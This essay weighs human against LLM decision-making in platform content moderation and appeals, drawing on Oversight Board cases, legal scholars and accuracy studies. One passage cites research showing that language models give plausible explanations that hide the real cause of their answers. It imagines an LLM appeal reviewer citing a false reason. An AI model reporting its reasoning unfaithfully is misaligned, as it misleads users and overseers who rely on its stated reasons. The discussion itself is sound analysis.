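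The Board accepted that platforms need automation to find posts and may need to remove child abuse images and non-consensual intimate images automatically to prevent immediate harm. But it found that enforcement by automation alone, especially with technology that takes little account of context, removes too much legitimate speech. It wrote that platforms should let users appeal automated removals to a human so that mistakes can be repaired, though its formal recommendation on human appeals covered only removals under the adult nudity rule. It also asked Facebook to tell users when it had used software to take action against them, and to keep auditing a representative sample of automated removals.

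The LexTech Institute, in a legal blog post, reads the decision as recognising a "right to a human decision". That goes somewhat further than the Board's reasoning, which treats human review mainly as a way to correct software errors. The error in this case was also fixable. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast Self Exam* (2024), Meta later published information showing that it had improved its detection of text in images. On the audit, Meta replied that it already did such work but published nothing to show this.

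### How well models read context now

The software that removed the breast cancer post detected nudity and little else. An LLM can consider the picture, the caption and the exception together. In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a study for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Wisniak (2025) thinks a better grasp of context is perhaps the main advantage of using LLMs for moderation.

The experiments she cites had mixed results. In one, GPT-4o, given some context, worked out up to 98.5 percent of the altered words people use to get past filters, such as "unalive" for "suicide". In another, an LLM correctly allowed 92.3 percent of the posts that broke no rule but caught only 43.1 percent of those that did. She also expects LLMs to struggle in wars and other crises, when people coin slurs and references absent from the training data.

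Newer models are clearly better than older ones at detecting satire. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the words in sentences from Romanian news sites with English, German, French or Italian ones, then had models classify the sentences as satirical or factual. Their measure averages performance on both kinds of sentence, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. Older open models scored between 37 and 55 percent. Without special training, Gemma 4 31B scored 68.1 percent and GPT-5 mini 69.5 percent. Training on similar examples raised Gemma's score to 72.6 percent on a set of sentences that people had checked.

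These scores are far from perfect, but the test was harder than moderation in some respects. The researchers gave the models a single sentence without the article around it and replaced the names of people and places with tags. Human readers might also miss a joke about a politician if they didn't know which politician it was about.

AI systems did worse on slurs. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, gave eight systems 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs, and compared the systems' answers with the majority view of people from the communities concerned. The systems scored between -0.10 and 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the n-word, nearly all scored below zero. Calling every post reclaimed would have been right about 59 percent of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system beat that, and only after the researchers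 added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt.

Definitions sometimes reduced a model's errors without making it better at distinguishing reclaimed language from hateful language. When the researchers told ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, that reclaimed language was allowed, it became less likely to flag either kind. It made fewer mistakes on this set of posts because most of them used reclaimed language.

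GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, three of the general-purpose models in the test, date from 2024, so the study is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The standard of comparison is also a problem, because the people who set it often disagreed. The posts and labels come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), in which 21 people from the affected communities judged the posts. Their agreement with one another, on a similar scale, was only 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. The sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers. The disagreement still matters for the claim about context, because if the people a slur targets can't agree on whether a post is hateful, a platform can't expect a human reviewer to find the right answer where software fails.

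Often the missing information is the speaker's identity. A platform could try to guess from a user's data whether he is gay or Black, but Kaye lists this kind of inference among the threats to privacy. An appeal is better because the user can choose to explain who he is and what he meant. This is a good reason to let users explain themselves when they appeal, but it supports appeals to a human only if people use the explanation better than models do.

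Humans may well judge speech better than automated systems in disputed cases. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of five years of moderation decisions in 24 Reddit communities, found that about one case in seven was disputed. Human moderators frequently reversed automated removals, and did so more as they gained experience. The disputed cases were also intrinsically harder for language models. But these moderators worked in particular communities whose habits they could learn, which gave them a large advantage over a contractor who sees posts from everywhere.

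The same caution applies to less common languages. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cites research by the Center for Democracy and Technology that found persistent inequities in the moderation of four languages with little training data. The EFF recommends that automation help human moderators rather than replace them, partly because people can interpret context. But to interpret a joke in Tamil, a person must know Tamil and the events behind the joke. A reviewer who reads it through machine translation could easily do worse than a good model.

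The claim about context was true of the nudity classifier in 2020 and still partly true of the models of 2024, though it is probably getting weaker. Where it still holds, it supports giving difficult posts to readers with the right background, which most people lack for most posts.

### Speaking as a member of a community

A person who is wrongly refused a loan loses money or an opportunity, and a later loan with compensation might make up for it. But suppose a woman's comments about her town's flood defences disappear while her neighbours are debating the issue. The neighbours then decide without hearing her, and restoring the comments afterwards won't change that. They lose something too, because freedom of expression includes the freedom to hear what others think.

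Dietrich thinks the largest platforms, though private property, have become more like a public market, because so many people rely on them for public discussion and the companies largely set the rules for it. In Dietrich's example, Susan doesn't violate Oliver's freedom of expression if she leaves him out of her garden party because she dislikes his politics, but a city council would if it banned him from the market for the same reason. The comparison with a market is much less plausible for a forum about chess.

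A moderation dispute can affect the standing of the people a post targets as well as the person who wrote it. Dietrich draws on Jeremy Waldron's argument that hate speech laws protect people's assurance that others recognise them as members of society in good standing. The neighbour whose compatriots were called vermin has a claim to that assurance. Dietrich adds that hate speech can frighten its targets into staying silent.

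To support a human judge, the claim also needs the premise that only members of a community may exclude someone from it. Without that premise, the seriousness of silencing someone shows only that a platform should take care, give reasons and correct its mistakes. The premise is close to the role-reversal argument, and it suits a Reddit group moderated by its own members better than it suits Facebook, where the reviewer may never have heard of the town or its flood defences.

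Dietrich regards deletion by AI as a high-risk use that needs regulation, but he doesn't himself conclude that a person must judge each post. He thinks the only feasible human supervision is to monitor a system's overall activity afterwards. He admits that this will leave some individuals without full protection, and accepts it because unchecked hate speech would silence others.

The claim about standing is strongest for account closures, because they stop a user from taking part at all, whereas a user who loses one comment can still write another.

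### Stopping posts before anyone sees them

In seventeenth-century England, printers needed a licence from a censor before they could publish. Such arrangements have been suspect in free speech law ever since. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and the American Convention on Human Rights, which binds many Latin American countries, forbids prior censorship with a narrow exception for protecting children at public entertainments. One reason for this suspicion is that the public can't judge whether a censor was right about something it never saw. Another is that a censor can stop a publication with far less effort than a prosecutor needs to win a trial.

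Some moderation has the same features. Hash matching can block a picture at upload, and AutoMod can hold back a chat message before other viewers see it. The analogy is weaker when a platform removes a post after publication, but only slightly if the removal happens within seconds.

A more important difference is that prior restraint law mainly limits governments, while platforms are companies. But governments sometimes ask platforms to use filters. Kaye notes that in March 2018 the European Commission called on platforms to use automatic filters against terrorist content, and suggested human review only in some cases. A company that installs a filter because a government wants it is much more like a state censor.

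Greater accuracy doesn't resolve this objection and can make the problem worse. If a government bans criticism of the president, a filter that catches every sarcastic remark about him does more harm than one that misses half. Wisniak warns that LLMs could help authoritarian governments find dissent and make censorship harder to evade. A model that can decode disguised words to find threats on a platform would also help a government find its critics.

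She also worries that many platforms will build on the same few models. If a developer's model wrongly treats pro-Palestinian users as terrorists, platforms that adopt it may all silence them. Human reviewers' inconsistency is usually a fault, but it makes them less likely to all make the same mistake at once.

Still, the censors who licensed books were human, and having a person read each post before publication would be as much a prior restraint as having software do it. The objection to prior restraint is to the timing of the decision and the power behind it. American law offers a more suitable remedy. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court held that a state that screened films in advance had to prove that a film was unprotected, and that a court had to be able to decide quickly. The equivalent for a platform would be a fast appeal to somebody independent. The Brazilian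 user needed the post back in October, so a careful human review in December came too late. An automated appeal could have been fast enough, but one run by Facebook would not have been independent.

### Spam and fraud

All three claims are weak for spam and fraud, which account for much of content moderation. If a network of fake accounts posts the same advertisement for counterfeit sunglasses 10,000 times, the meaning is hardly in doubt, the accounts have no standing in the community, and the public loses little if a filter stops the advertisements before they appear. Requiring a person to read each one would take time that reviewers could spend on satire or slurs.

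Software sometimes mistakes real people for fraudsters, as Camille Hanson's case suggests. A user in that position may lose her place in a community and her income, so the claim about standing applies to the consequences. But the appeal has little to do with interpreting speech. Whether someone hijacked an account or whether a business is real is a question of fact, which a reviewer would answer with login records and identity documents. A user who wants a human to decide such an appeal must therefore rely mostly on the general arguments about dignity and error, as she would if a bank had frozen her account.

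## The case for letting machines decide, appeals included

People who would rather let machines decide compare the machine with the reviewer a platform would actually employ, while people who argue for a human judge tend to imagine a good one, who has time, knows the background and wants to get the answer right. In practice, a user who insists on a human may get a worse decision, days later and without reasons, from a reviewer whose job is making her ill. It is then hard to see why respect for the user requires a human, even on appeal.

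### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes perhaps the fullest version of this case in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He writes about governments, with examples such as welfare and bail, but much of his reasoning also applies to platforms. He points out that people take part in every machine decision, because they choose the data and the goal. He concludes that a right to a human decision must be a right to have a person step in at one particular moment, after the software has classified somebody, and he asks what makes human involvement at that moment so valuable.

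He considers several answers and thinks none of them supports a general right. People are often less accurate than machines at tasks both can do. Governments make many decisions without giving reasons, and human officials also rely on generalisations. On the worry that machines concentrate power, he doubts that individuals can weaken a large organisation by filing separate appeals.

Huq also thinks dignity may favour the machine. Someone who applies for welfare in person has a powerful stranger inspect her failings, and the stranger may dislike her. He mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that some people find easier to talk to because they "don't feel judged". On a platform, a woman appealing the removal of a photograph of her mastectomy scar might prefer that nobody at the company look at it. This is a good reason to let her choose a machine to review her appeal, though it doesn't help a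 user who wants a person to do it.

He answers the argument from mercy by saying that mercy is discretionary, so nobody is entitled to it, and the hope of receiving it can't support a right. That seems correct about rights, but a system with no room for mercy may still be a worse system, as Henderson and Brennan-Marquez claim.

Huq suspects that people want a human to decide partly out of habit, and that our children may find machine decisions unremarkable. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* also suggests that public preferences for human decisions may fade. In the meantime, following those preferences can lead to worse decisions. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave up a highly effective tool for locating defective water pipes under pressure from residents. The city went back to relying on human judgment and found defective pipes far less often.

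### How appeals can add mistakes

The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when "one conscientious human being" looked into it. Her story seems to show why people need human review.

Huq replies that we have to consider everyone who would use the appeal. Some will be Catherine Taylors, but others will be what he calls Elizabeth Taylors, people whom the software refused correctly and who hope to talk their way out of it. A reviewer can't easily tell them apart, and Huq expects people with more money and education to appeal more often. In his Psyche essay *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong*, he imagines wealthy parents contesting low grades that their children deserved. If the reviewers give in, more grades will be wrong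 than before.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen on a platform. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them by mistake, and 200 users appeal: 40 whose posts broke no rule and 160 whose posts did. A reviewer who gets four in five appeals right will restore 32 of the 40 posts that broke no rule, but also 32 of the 160 that did. The platform ends up with 50 mistakes, as many as before. Mistakes fall to 30 if she gets nine in ten appeals right, and rise to 70 if she gets only seven in ten right.

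If the reviewer is equally accurate on both kinds of appeal, she reduces mistakes only if her accuracy exceeds the share of appeals that deserve to fail, which is 80 percent here. This assumes that a wrongly removed joke and a wrongly restored insult are equally bad. Somebody who thinks wrongful removals are twice as bad should accept a reviewer who is right just over two-thirds of the time. The same calculation applies to an LLM hearing these appeals.

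Huq's evidence that human reviewers fall short comes mostly from criminal justice. In two studies he cites, probation officers who overrode a tool for assessing the risk of reoffending made the assessments less accurate overall. After the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, sentencing differences between judges grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities did too.

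This evidence is only moderately relevant to speech. Statistical methods have predicted crime better than intuition for decades, but working out whether a caption is a joke is a different task, and the person who appeals often has information that the software lacked. A judge who departs from the guidelines also hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Still, the evidence undermines the assumption that adding a human can only help.

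### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. The system must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's common standards of performance, and should respect due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical meaning of "well calibrated", which is that a system's probabilities match reality, so that about 90 of every 100 posts it scores at 0.9 break the rule. People could enforce the right Huq proposes in court, but they would complain that the system was bad, rather than that it had decided their case wrongly.

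Huq would therefore ask whether the system that classified Catherine Taylor was flawed, since a mistake alone does not prove that anyone wronged her. He compares this with criminal trials, where the reasonable doubt standard means accepting that juries will convict some innocent people. But a court that accepts this risk in advance should still free a prisoner once it learns that he is innocent. Similarly, a user who can show that her post was a joke wants it restored even if the system is right about nearly everyone else. Huq's argument is a good reason to spend money on fixing the system but a weaker reason to refuse her an appeal, particularly if the appeal is cheap.

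However, Huq thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component, and in 2020 he did not expect this to change in the foreseeable future. Deciding whether a comment dehumanises people has an ethical component, unlike finding out whether a hacker has used someone's account. By Huq's test, machines could therefore do much of the moderation of spam and fraud, but probably not of hate speech.

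Solove and Matsumi (2024) would set a stricter limit. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle and might never be. They also object that automated decisions rely too much on what can be put into numbers, though this objection is stronger against a credit score than against an LLM. But they agree with Huq that people often do badly when they review what an algorithm has produced.

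Someone who wants LLMs to moderate speech could reply that a platform's staff made the ethical choices when they wrote the rules, and that the model only has to apply them. This argument works for a rule that bans showing uncovered nipples and lists the exceptions. But whoever applies a rule against dehumanising language has to make some of the ethical choices too.

### Consistency and accuracy

One reason to prefer machines is that human reviewers often disagree. In May 2023, during a political crisis in Pakistan, a politician told parliament that public officials, himself included, should face "sacrifice" and "hanging". A news outlet posted the video on Facebook, and Meta's software flagged it 45 times as possible incitement to violence. Two human reviewers then looked at it and disagreed about whether it broke the rules. Specialists at Meta concluded that it didn't. Meta referred the case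 to the Oversight Board, which agreed in 2024 that the video should stay up.

Whether people can watch a speech in their own parliament shouldn't depend on which of two reviewers opens the file. A model with fixed settings could give every copy of the video the same answer. LLMs aren't perfectly consistent, since a small change in the instructions can change the result, but a platform can measure this by running the same post many times. It can't easily run the same test on a moderator, who may remember the first review.

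But the software in this case consistently flagged a video that broke no rule, and it would have deleted legitimate news if Meta had set it to remove whatever it flagged. People reached the right answer because their disagreement was visible and somebody with more knowledge settled it, but few posts get that much attention. So although the case is good evidence against relying on a single ordinary reviewer, it offers only weak support for relying on software instead.

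The most direct comparison of accuracy comes from Meta. heise relays a Financial Times report that in the company's internal tests, LLMs made 13 percent fewer errors than people on average and found 10 percent more violations. If people got 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, the models would get 87 wrong. The reported figures don't include the human error rate, so the improvement could be large or small in absolute terms. They also don't show which languages and kinds of post Meta tested, or whether wrongful removals fell as much as missed violations.

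Meta has said little about its method beyond the comparison with its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers' answers count as correct, the tests can show that a model agrees with them more often than an ordinary contractor does, but not that it is better than they are. The tests also can't detect mistakes that the model and the reviewers share.

Meta reports larger gains for some kinds of content. In early tests, its systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, none of which an existing review team had caught. These results are impressive, but they mostly concern deception and solicitation, so they don't measure how well the models handle satire or reclaimed slurs.

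A model's average performance doesn't show how well it would handle appeals. Users choose which decisions to contest, so appealed posts are an unusual mix, including many whose authors have something to explain. A model could do better than people on average and still do worse on those posts.

Meta also has a financial interest in the answer. According to 凤凰网科技, people familiar with the plan said it could save the company billions of dollars a year. That is a good reason to want the test data published, though it doesn't make the results wrong. If the results hold up for a given kind of post, the argument for letting machines decide those cases is hard to resist, because a platform that used human reviewers would be knowingly removing more innocent posts.

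### The cost to reviewers

Human review also harms some of the people who do it. Moderators watch killings and sexual abuse so that users don't have to. The 140 diagnoses of severe post-traumatic stress disorder that RMIT reported at one consultancy show that the harm can be grave, but not how common it is. *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (Spence et al., 2024) surveyed moderators and found that those with more frequent exposure to distressing material reported more psychological distress, though supportive colleagues reduced the effect. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health.

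Human moderators have often been poorly paid. *The Trauma Floor* (Casey Newton, 2019) reported that moderators at a contractor in Phoenix earned $28,800 a year, while the median Facebook employee earned $240,000. *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (Billy Perrigo, 2022) reported that some of Facebook's moderators in Kenya took home as little as $1.50 an hour. These figures are several years old, and conditions vary between contractors.

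Suppose a man posts a video of a beheading, software removes it, and the law gives him a right to human review. He can then make a low-paid stranger watch the beheading by pressing a button. If nobody may treat a person merely as a means, that rule must protect the reviewer too. She has a stronger complaint than he does about losing a video he had no business posting, because watching it may disturb her sleep for years.

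Judges and pathologists look at terrible things for other people's benefit, and we don't usually think this violates their dignity. They have decent pay, time to do the work properly and the authority to make real decisions. Most of what is wrong with a moderator's job comes from its conditions, which a platform could improve if it were willing to pay. Protecting users' dignity therefore doesn't have to harm moderators' dignity, but it probably will if a law requires human review and ignores reviewers' working conditions.

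Lawmakers could also divide appeals by content, with humans hearing those about jokes and arguments and software handling those about the most graphic images. Most appeals don't require anyone to watch a beheading, and Meta already considers repetitive review of graphic material better suited to technology. A human would review a beheading video only if there were a real question about it, for instance because a journalist had posted it as evidence of a war crime.

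Replacing human reviewers with machines doesn't necessarily help the reviewers. heise expects contractors to lose work first, as Meta lets their contracts run out. A moderator who already has a trauma disorder would then lose their wages too. People still have to look at disturbing material to train the models and check their answers.

### An appeal heard by a language model

The newest argument for letting machines decide appeals is that they could hold better hearings than people do. When platforms had only classifiers, an automated appeal was hardly a hearing, because a classifier produces a score without taking the user's explanation into account. An LLM can read the explanation and respond to it.

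Suppose the user who posted the burnt lasagne and the joke about killing her husband appeals in Portuguese, writing that he ruined dinner, that he laughed at the caption, and that the platform has left up dozens of similar jokes. An LLM could examine the picture, answer each of her three points in Portuguese and restore the post within seconds. It could also ask her a question if it were unsure. A reviewer with a strict time limit might see the word "kill" and uphold the removal without reading what she wrote. If she wants her side of the story considered, the LLM offers her more than that reviewer does.

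For this to be a real hearing, the LLM must have the power to restore the post. It should be independent of the system that removed it, because a model that misread the caption once may well misread it again. A platform could use a different developer's model, or at least not show the model the first decision.

The reasons an LLM gives for a decision must also have influenced it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which models were shown multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A for the next question, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. An LLM hearing an appeal might similarly uphold a removal because the user wrote in dialect but cite the rule on threats, and the user would then waste her time arguing about threats.

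Huq would point out that we can't see into human minds either, and that a tired reviewer can also invent a reason for a decision after making it. A platform can test an LLM more easily than a person, by rewriting the same appeal in standard language and checking whether the result changes. But the user would have to rely on the platform to run the test and act on the result.

Using LLMs to decide appeals would also make it easier for users who broke the rules to win with insincere appeals. A user could have another LLM write a moving appeal, test versions of it on several accounts and keep the one that worked. Human reviewers can be fooled in the same way, but an LLM reviewer answers within seconds, so users could practise more quickly.

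This case is stronger against some versions of the dignity objection than others. An LLM that considers a user's explanation, can change the result and gives her reasons would provide most of what Mashaw wanted from a hearing. It would also weaken the complaint that software treats people as things, at least where that means nobody looked at what she did.

A better hearing by a machine would not satisfy someone who wants another person to recognise her, or who wants a judge who could be in her place. It also doesn't make anyone answerable to her for the decision, so the platform would still need to name a responsible officer. Susienka would ask for more than that when the stakes are high.

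A platform could have an LLM decide every appeal immediately and let users who lose ask for a human reviewer. The LLM would correct most of the easy mistakes within seconds, leaving human reviewers with fewer cases and more time for each. But reviewers might see the LLM's fluent reasons first and simply agree with them.

### The Oversight Board's response

The week after Meta announced its plan for LLM moderation in March 2026, the Oversight Board's four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, replied in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They wrote that the plan could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations and catch violations on a scale that human reviewers can't reach. They also welcomed the prospect of better moderation in languages with little training data and of sparing reviewers some of the worst material. The Board has not rejected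 LLM moderation or insisted on keeping people in every decision.

The risks they named include trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language, as well as bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). They worried that safeguards wouldn't keep pace with sudden crises, and that LLMs would effectively decide what people may say without human rights at the core of those decisions. They asked Meta for regular audits of how the models perform and public test results covering different cultures and conflict zones. They wanted independent oversight "regardless of whether content moderation is conducted by people or by artificial intelligence".

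In their reply, the co-chairs don't ask for a person to hear each appeal. In the 2021 breast cancer case, the Board had written that platforms should let users appeal automated removals to a human. The reply was a short response to an announcement, so the co-chairs may still believe that, but they emphasize testing the system.

On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board asked the public for evidence on how LLMs compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a case to a person, and how appeals should work (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026). The Board plans to publish guidance for the whole industry, based partly on early access to Meta's new system. That access could make it one of the few outside bodies to have seen the system at work, but it is confidential, so others may not be able to check what the Board learned.

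CyberWell (2026), a group that tracks antisemitism online, responded to the call two weeks later. It complained that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against popular accounts that repeatedly spread hate. An LLM that couldn't see an account's follower count might treat a celebrity like everyone else, if the platform's staff didn't overrule it.

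## The case for checking the system instead of every complaint

Much of the dispute about human and machine judges is over who should review a contested post. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, thinks lawmakers focus too much on reviewing individual posts, whether a person or a machine does it. In her view, a platform's staff make the most important decisions earlier, when they design the system, and an appeal about one post rarely affects those decisions.

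### Choices that no appeal reaches

Douek argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that most people picture content moderation as an online version of the courts. The platform writes rules as a legislature would, moderators apply them as judges would, and unhappy users appeal. Lawmakers who share this view try to make platforms accountable by giving users more notice, explanations and appeals. Douek thinks the result is "accountability theatre", because a platform works more like a huge public agency than a court. Facebook removed 933 million pieces of content in 2021, more than 2.5 million a day, according to *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (Pluralistic, 2022), Cory Doctorow's summary of a draft of her article.

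In an interview for Hendrix's *The Sunday Show* (2022), a technology policy podcast, Douek describes how Facebook banned advertisements for masks at the start of the pandemic and, in enforcing the ban, also took down posts by volunteers who were making them. An appeal could have restored one volunteer's post, but it couldn't have settled how strictly to enforce the ban. Looser enforcement would spare more volunteers but let more counterfeit masks through, and a reviewer looking at one post can't weigh that tradeoff. Douek had already argued in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) that moderation at this scale always involves mistakes, so a platform has to decide how many to accept and which kind it prefers.

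Looking at a single post can even mislead a reviewer. Before the 2016 US election, Russian operatives spread mostly unobjectionable material, including Bernie Sanders colouring books. The problem was that the accounts were working together and misrepresenting who ran them, so a conscientious reviewer who saw only the colouring book would restore it.

Appeals also give a skewed picture of a platform's mistakes. Douek cites a quarterly report in which the Oversight Board counted 20 appeals to restore a user's own post for every appeal to remove someone else's. She doubts that Facebook wrongly removes posts 20 times as often as it wrongly leaves them up. People care more about their own posts. If a platform corrected only the mistakes that users appealed, it would mostly help people who post and do little for people like the neighbour in the parking dispute.

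Douek's remedies target the organisation. She wants to separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or lobbying, since reporting on Facebook has shown other departments interfering in enforcement. Platforms would publish annual plans explaining what their rules are for, how they will enforce them and what could go wrong, followed by compliance reports and audits. They would also disclose how their errors are distributed and how often governments ask them to take posts down. She keeps a role for complaints, but a reviewer would handle them in bulk by examining all the decisions against users in one category over a certain period.

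She calls these proposals modest. She thinks the US Constitution would prevent the government from dictating error rates, and that much would therefore depend on what platforms choose to do once others can see their plans. She also points out that people who demand appeals to a human rarely offer data showing that such appeals make decisions more accurate. Nobody has shown that annual plans improve accuracy either.

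### One bad entry in a database

Matching databases are the clearest case for Douek's approach. Platforms share a database of terrorist images through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Suppose a woman films her street after an airstrike, and an armed group reposts the video with its logo and a call to arms. An employee at one platform tries to add the hash of the group's version to a shared database but adds the hash of the woman's original by mistake. Over the next week, software at several platforms takes down 10,000 copies of her video posted by her relatives, by journalists and by people collecting evidence of war crimes.

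Suppose 2 percent of these users appeal, and reviewers get four in five of the appeals right. The platforms restore 160 copies, and 9,840 stay down. Some reviewers uphold the removal because the file is marked as terrorist material and they assume it was marked for a reason. Unless somebody also corrects the entry, the software keeps removing new copies. A reviewer at one platform may be unable to change an entry that another platform added. In a Jotwell review of Douek's draft, Ari Waldman writes that a moderator can put a post back while "leaving the problems of training and institutional design untouched".

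One person can fix the mistake at its source by comparing the entry with the video and deleting the entry. If the platforms have recorded which entry caused each removal, their software can then restore all 10,000 copies, including those of users who never appealed. This takes much less work than reviewing 200 appeals and helps far more people.

But deleting the entry works only because the entry was wrong. Suppose the employee had correctly added the armed group's version, and a journalist then posted part of it to report on the group's propaganda. Deleting the entry would restore her report along with every copy of the propaganda. To restore only her report, a person or a program has to look at how she used the video. Fixing the source of a mistake therefore suits mistakes that many posts share, but a mistake about what one person meant still needs individual review.

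### Why a quick glance may not respect anyone

Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman make a similar argument about the Digital Services Act (DSA) in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). They think the law lets people supervise a platform's complaint system without reading every complaint, and that this would be better policy.

They start from Crootof and colleagues' list of reasons for involving a human. They reject job protection as a reason because the jobs are so bad, and they think other parts of the DSA already deal with liability. They also doubt that having a human review every complaint serves dignity, because a user would gain the power to make "some poorly paid and treated worker on the other side of the world" glance at his post. Blackwell (2025) supports their description of the work in *Content Moderation Futures*.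 A typical outsourced moderator reviews hundreds of items a day and has seconds to decide each one, using complicated policies that often change.

The remaining reasons for human review are to correct mistakes and explain decisions, and Griffin and Stallman think hurried reviewers do both badly. Moderators have strict quotas and tend to defer to the software, so with a heavier workload they would probably approve more of its decisions without checking them. The DSA also contains almost nothing about their pay, training or working conditions. A law that relied on thousands of people to protect users' rights would normally do more to ensure they could do the job.

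Their claim that reviewing every contested decision is impractical is less convincing. They report that YouTube removed 1.16 billion comments in three months. If users appealed 1 percent of those removals and each appeal took a minute, about 400 full-time reviewers could handle them. At ten minutes each, it would take about 4,000. Facebook alone had 15,000 moderators when they wrote. More people might appeal if they expected a careful reading, and reviewers would have to know the right languages, so platforms could need many more reviewers than this. Still, a rich platform could probably pay for a brief look at every appeal, and perhaps a much longer one, though that might not be the best use of the money.

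Griffin and Stallman would pay for a smaller, better-trained and better-paid workforce. Policy experts would review statistically representative samples of decisions and give detailed feedback. The software would have to show them what triggered a decision, and their corrections would have to change how it behaves. If it had misclassified news about terrorism as recruitment propaganda, for example, an expert would identify the features that distinguish the two. Staff could also focus on subjects that matter more at certain times, such as false claims before a close election, and watch for groups that flood the complaint system to get their opponents' posts removed.

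A representative sample can be small. If experts read 1,000 randomly chosen removals and find 50 mistakes, the true error rate is probably between about 3.6 and 6.4 percent, even if the platform removed 100 million posts. With so few posts to read, the experts could spend half an hour on a difficult one. But they would still need an employer willing to fund the work and act on the results. The moderation professionals in Blackwell's workshops described chronic underinvestment in safety, which would weaken audits as well as appeals.

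Griffin and Stallman make an exception for people who lose a whole account. Because the economic, reputational and emotional consequences can be serious, they think anyone who will completely lose access to a platform should generally be able to appeal to, and communicate properly with, a human customer service representative. If machine learning caused a mistaken closure, they think staff should find and relabel the training examples that contributed to it. Under this proposal, Jasmine Ault would have had someone to talk to, but the user who posted the burnt lasagne would have had to rely on the auditors.

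The exception shows that they object to a quick glance by a human, since they accept that an unhurried conversation with a person can be worth paying for. The exception also has a gap, because they would allow narrow exclusions for spam and duplicate accounts. A real person whom the software has mistaken for a spammer would lose her right to a human because of the mistake she wants to contest. The platform would have to let her dispute the spam label before using it to turn her away.

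### Machines for routine cases, people for hard ones

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?* (2019), Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, takes a position between giving everyone individual justice and supervising the system as a whole. He expects hybrid systems in which software decides routine cases and people decide hard ones. He compares this to a plane that flies mostly on autopilot, with a pilot who takes over in an emergency. Software is fast and cheap, and it can prevent some violations altogether. People are better at cases where following the rule blindly would give an absurd result, and Wu thinks those who lose are more likely to accept a decision from a person who has listened to them.

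Wu says a case can be hard because software can't understand the context, because important values conflict, or because the stakes are high enough to call for a person. His example of missing context is the sentence "I'm going to kill my husband", which may be a figure of speech. That was a reasonable example in 2019, but a current LLM would probably see that the caption on the lasagne photo was a joke. Better reading comprehension helps much less in deciding whether a politician's threats are too newsworthy to remove, or whether a machine should be able to end someone's livelihood.

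Someone has to recognise which cases are hard. The software that removed the breast cancer post classified it as routine nudity. If software sorts the cases, people will see the ones it marks as uncertain and miss the ones it gets wrong with high confidence. An appeal helps because it lets the user point out that her case is harder than it looked. Wu suggests that people could spend some of the time they save on working out which cases are hard. He also warns that a bad hybrid would keep humans only as "mere tokens of legitimization". Griffin and Stallman have a similar fear about a right to human review that amounts to only a glance.

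### What users would lose without appeals

A user can't learn from an audit why her own post was removed. If an audit finds that 97 percent of a platform's removals are correct, the woman who filmed her street still wants to know whether her video is among the other 3 percent. Huang and Grote distinguish justifying a model from contesting a decision. Experts have to judge whether a model's track record justifies using it on everyone, because most people lack the training. But the person affected by a past decision has to be able to contest it herself. A platform could pass every audit without giving her the information she needs to do that.

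Their distinction also shows a drawback of appeals. The developers and the institution using a model have to show that it is reliable, but a person who contests a decision has to find the mistake herself. A platform that relied on appeals alone would leave quality control to unpaid users, many of whom wouldn't know where to look.

Users do sometimes notice mistakes that auditors miss. Suppose one platform in the database example removed all 10,000 copies of the video, along with about 10 million other posts that month, and experts checked a random sample of 1,000 removals. On average, the sample would contain one copy, with a 37 percent chance of containing none. If the bad entry had removed only 300 copies, the experts would miss it about 97 percent of the time. But 200 appeals about the same entry would stand out if anyone sorted appeals by cause. Even without appeals, the experts could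 find the worst entries by checking those that removed the most posts, but they would probably still miss a mistake affecting a small language community.

A right to a well-supervised system may not give a remedy to the person that system has failed. A regulator might fine the platform and an auditor might get the threshold changed, but the user can't demand either, and neither necessarily restores her post. Douek's bulk reviews could restore posts, but a user would have to wait for somebody to choose her category. A remedy in the ordinary sense requires that the wronged person can start the process and get something from it. An independent decision-maker also helps. Chu (2026), in *The Role of Quasi Judicial Oversight*, compares the Oversight Board with the EU's dispute settlement bodies and prefers the EU model, partly because those bodies need formal certification while the Board has limited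 independence and a narrow jurisdiction.

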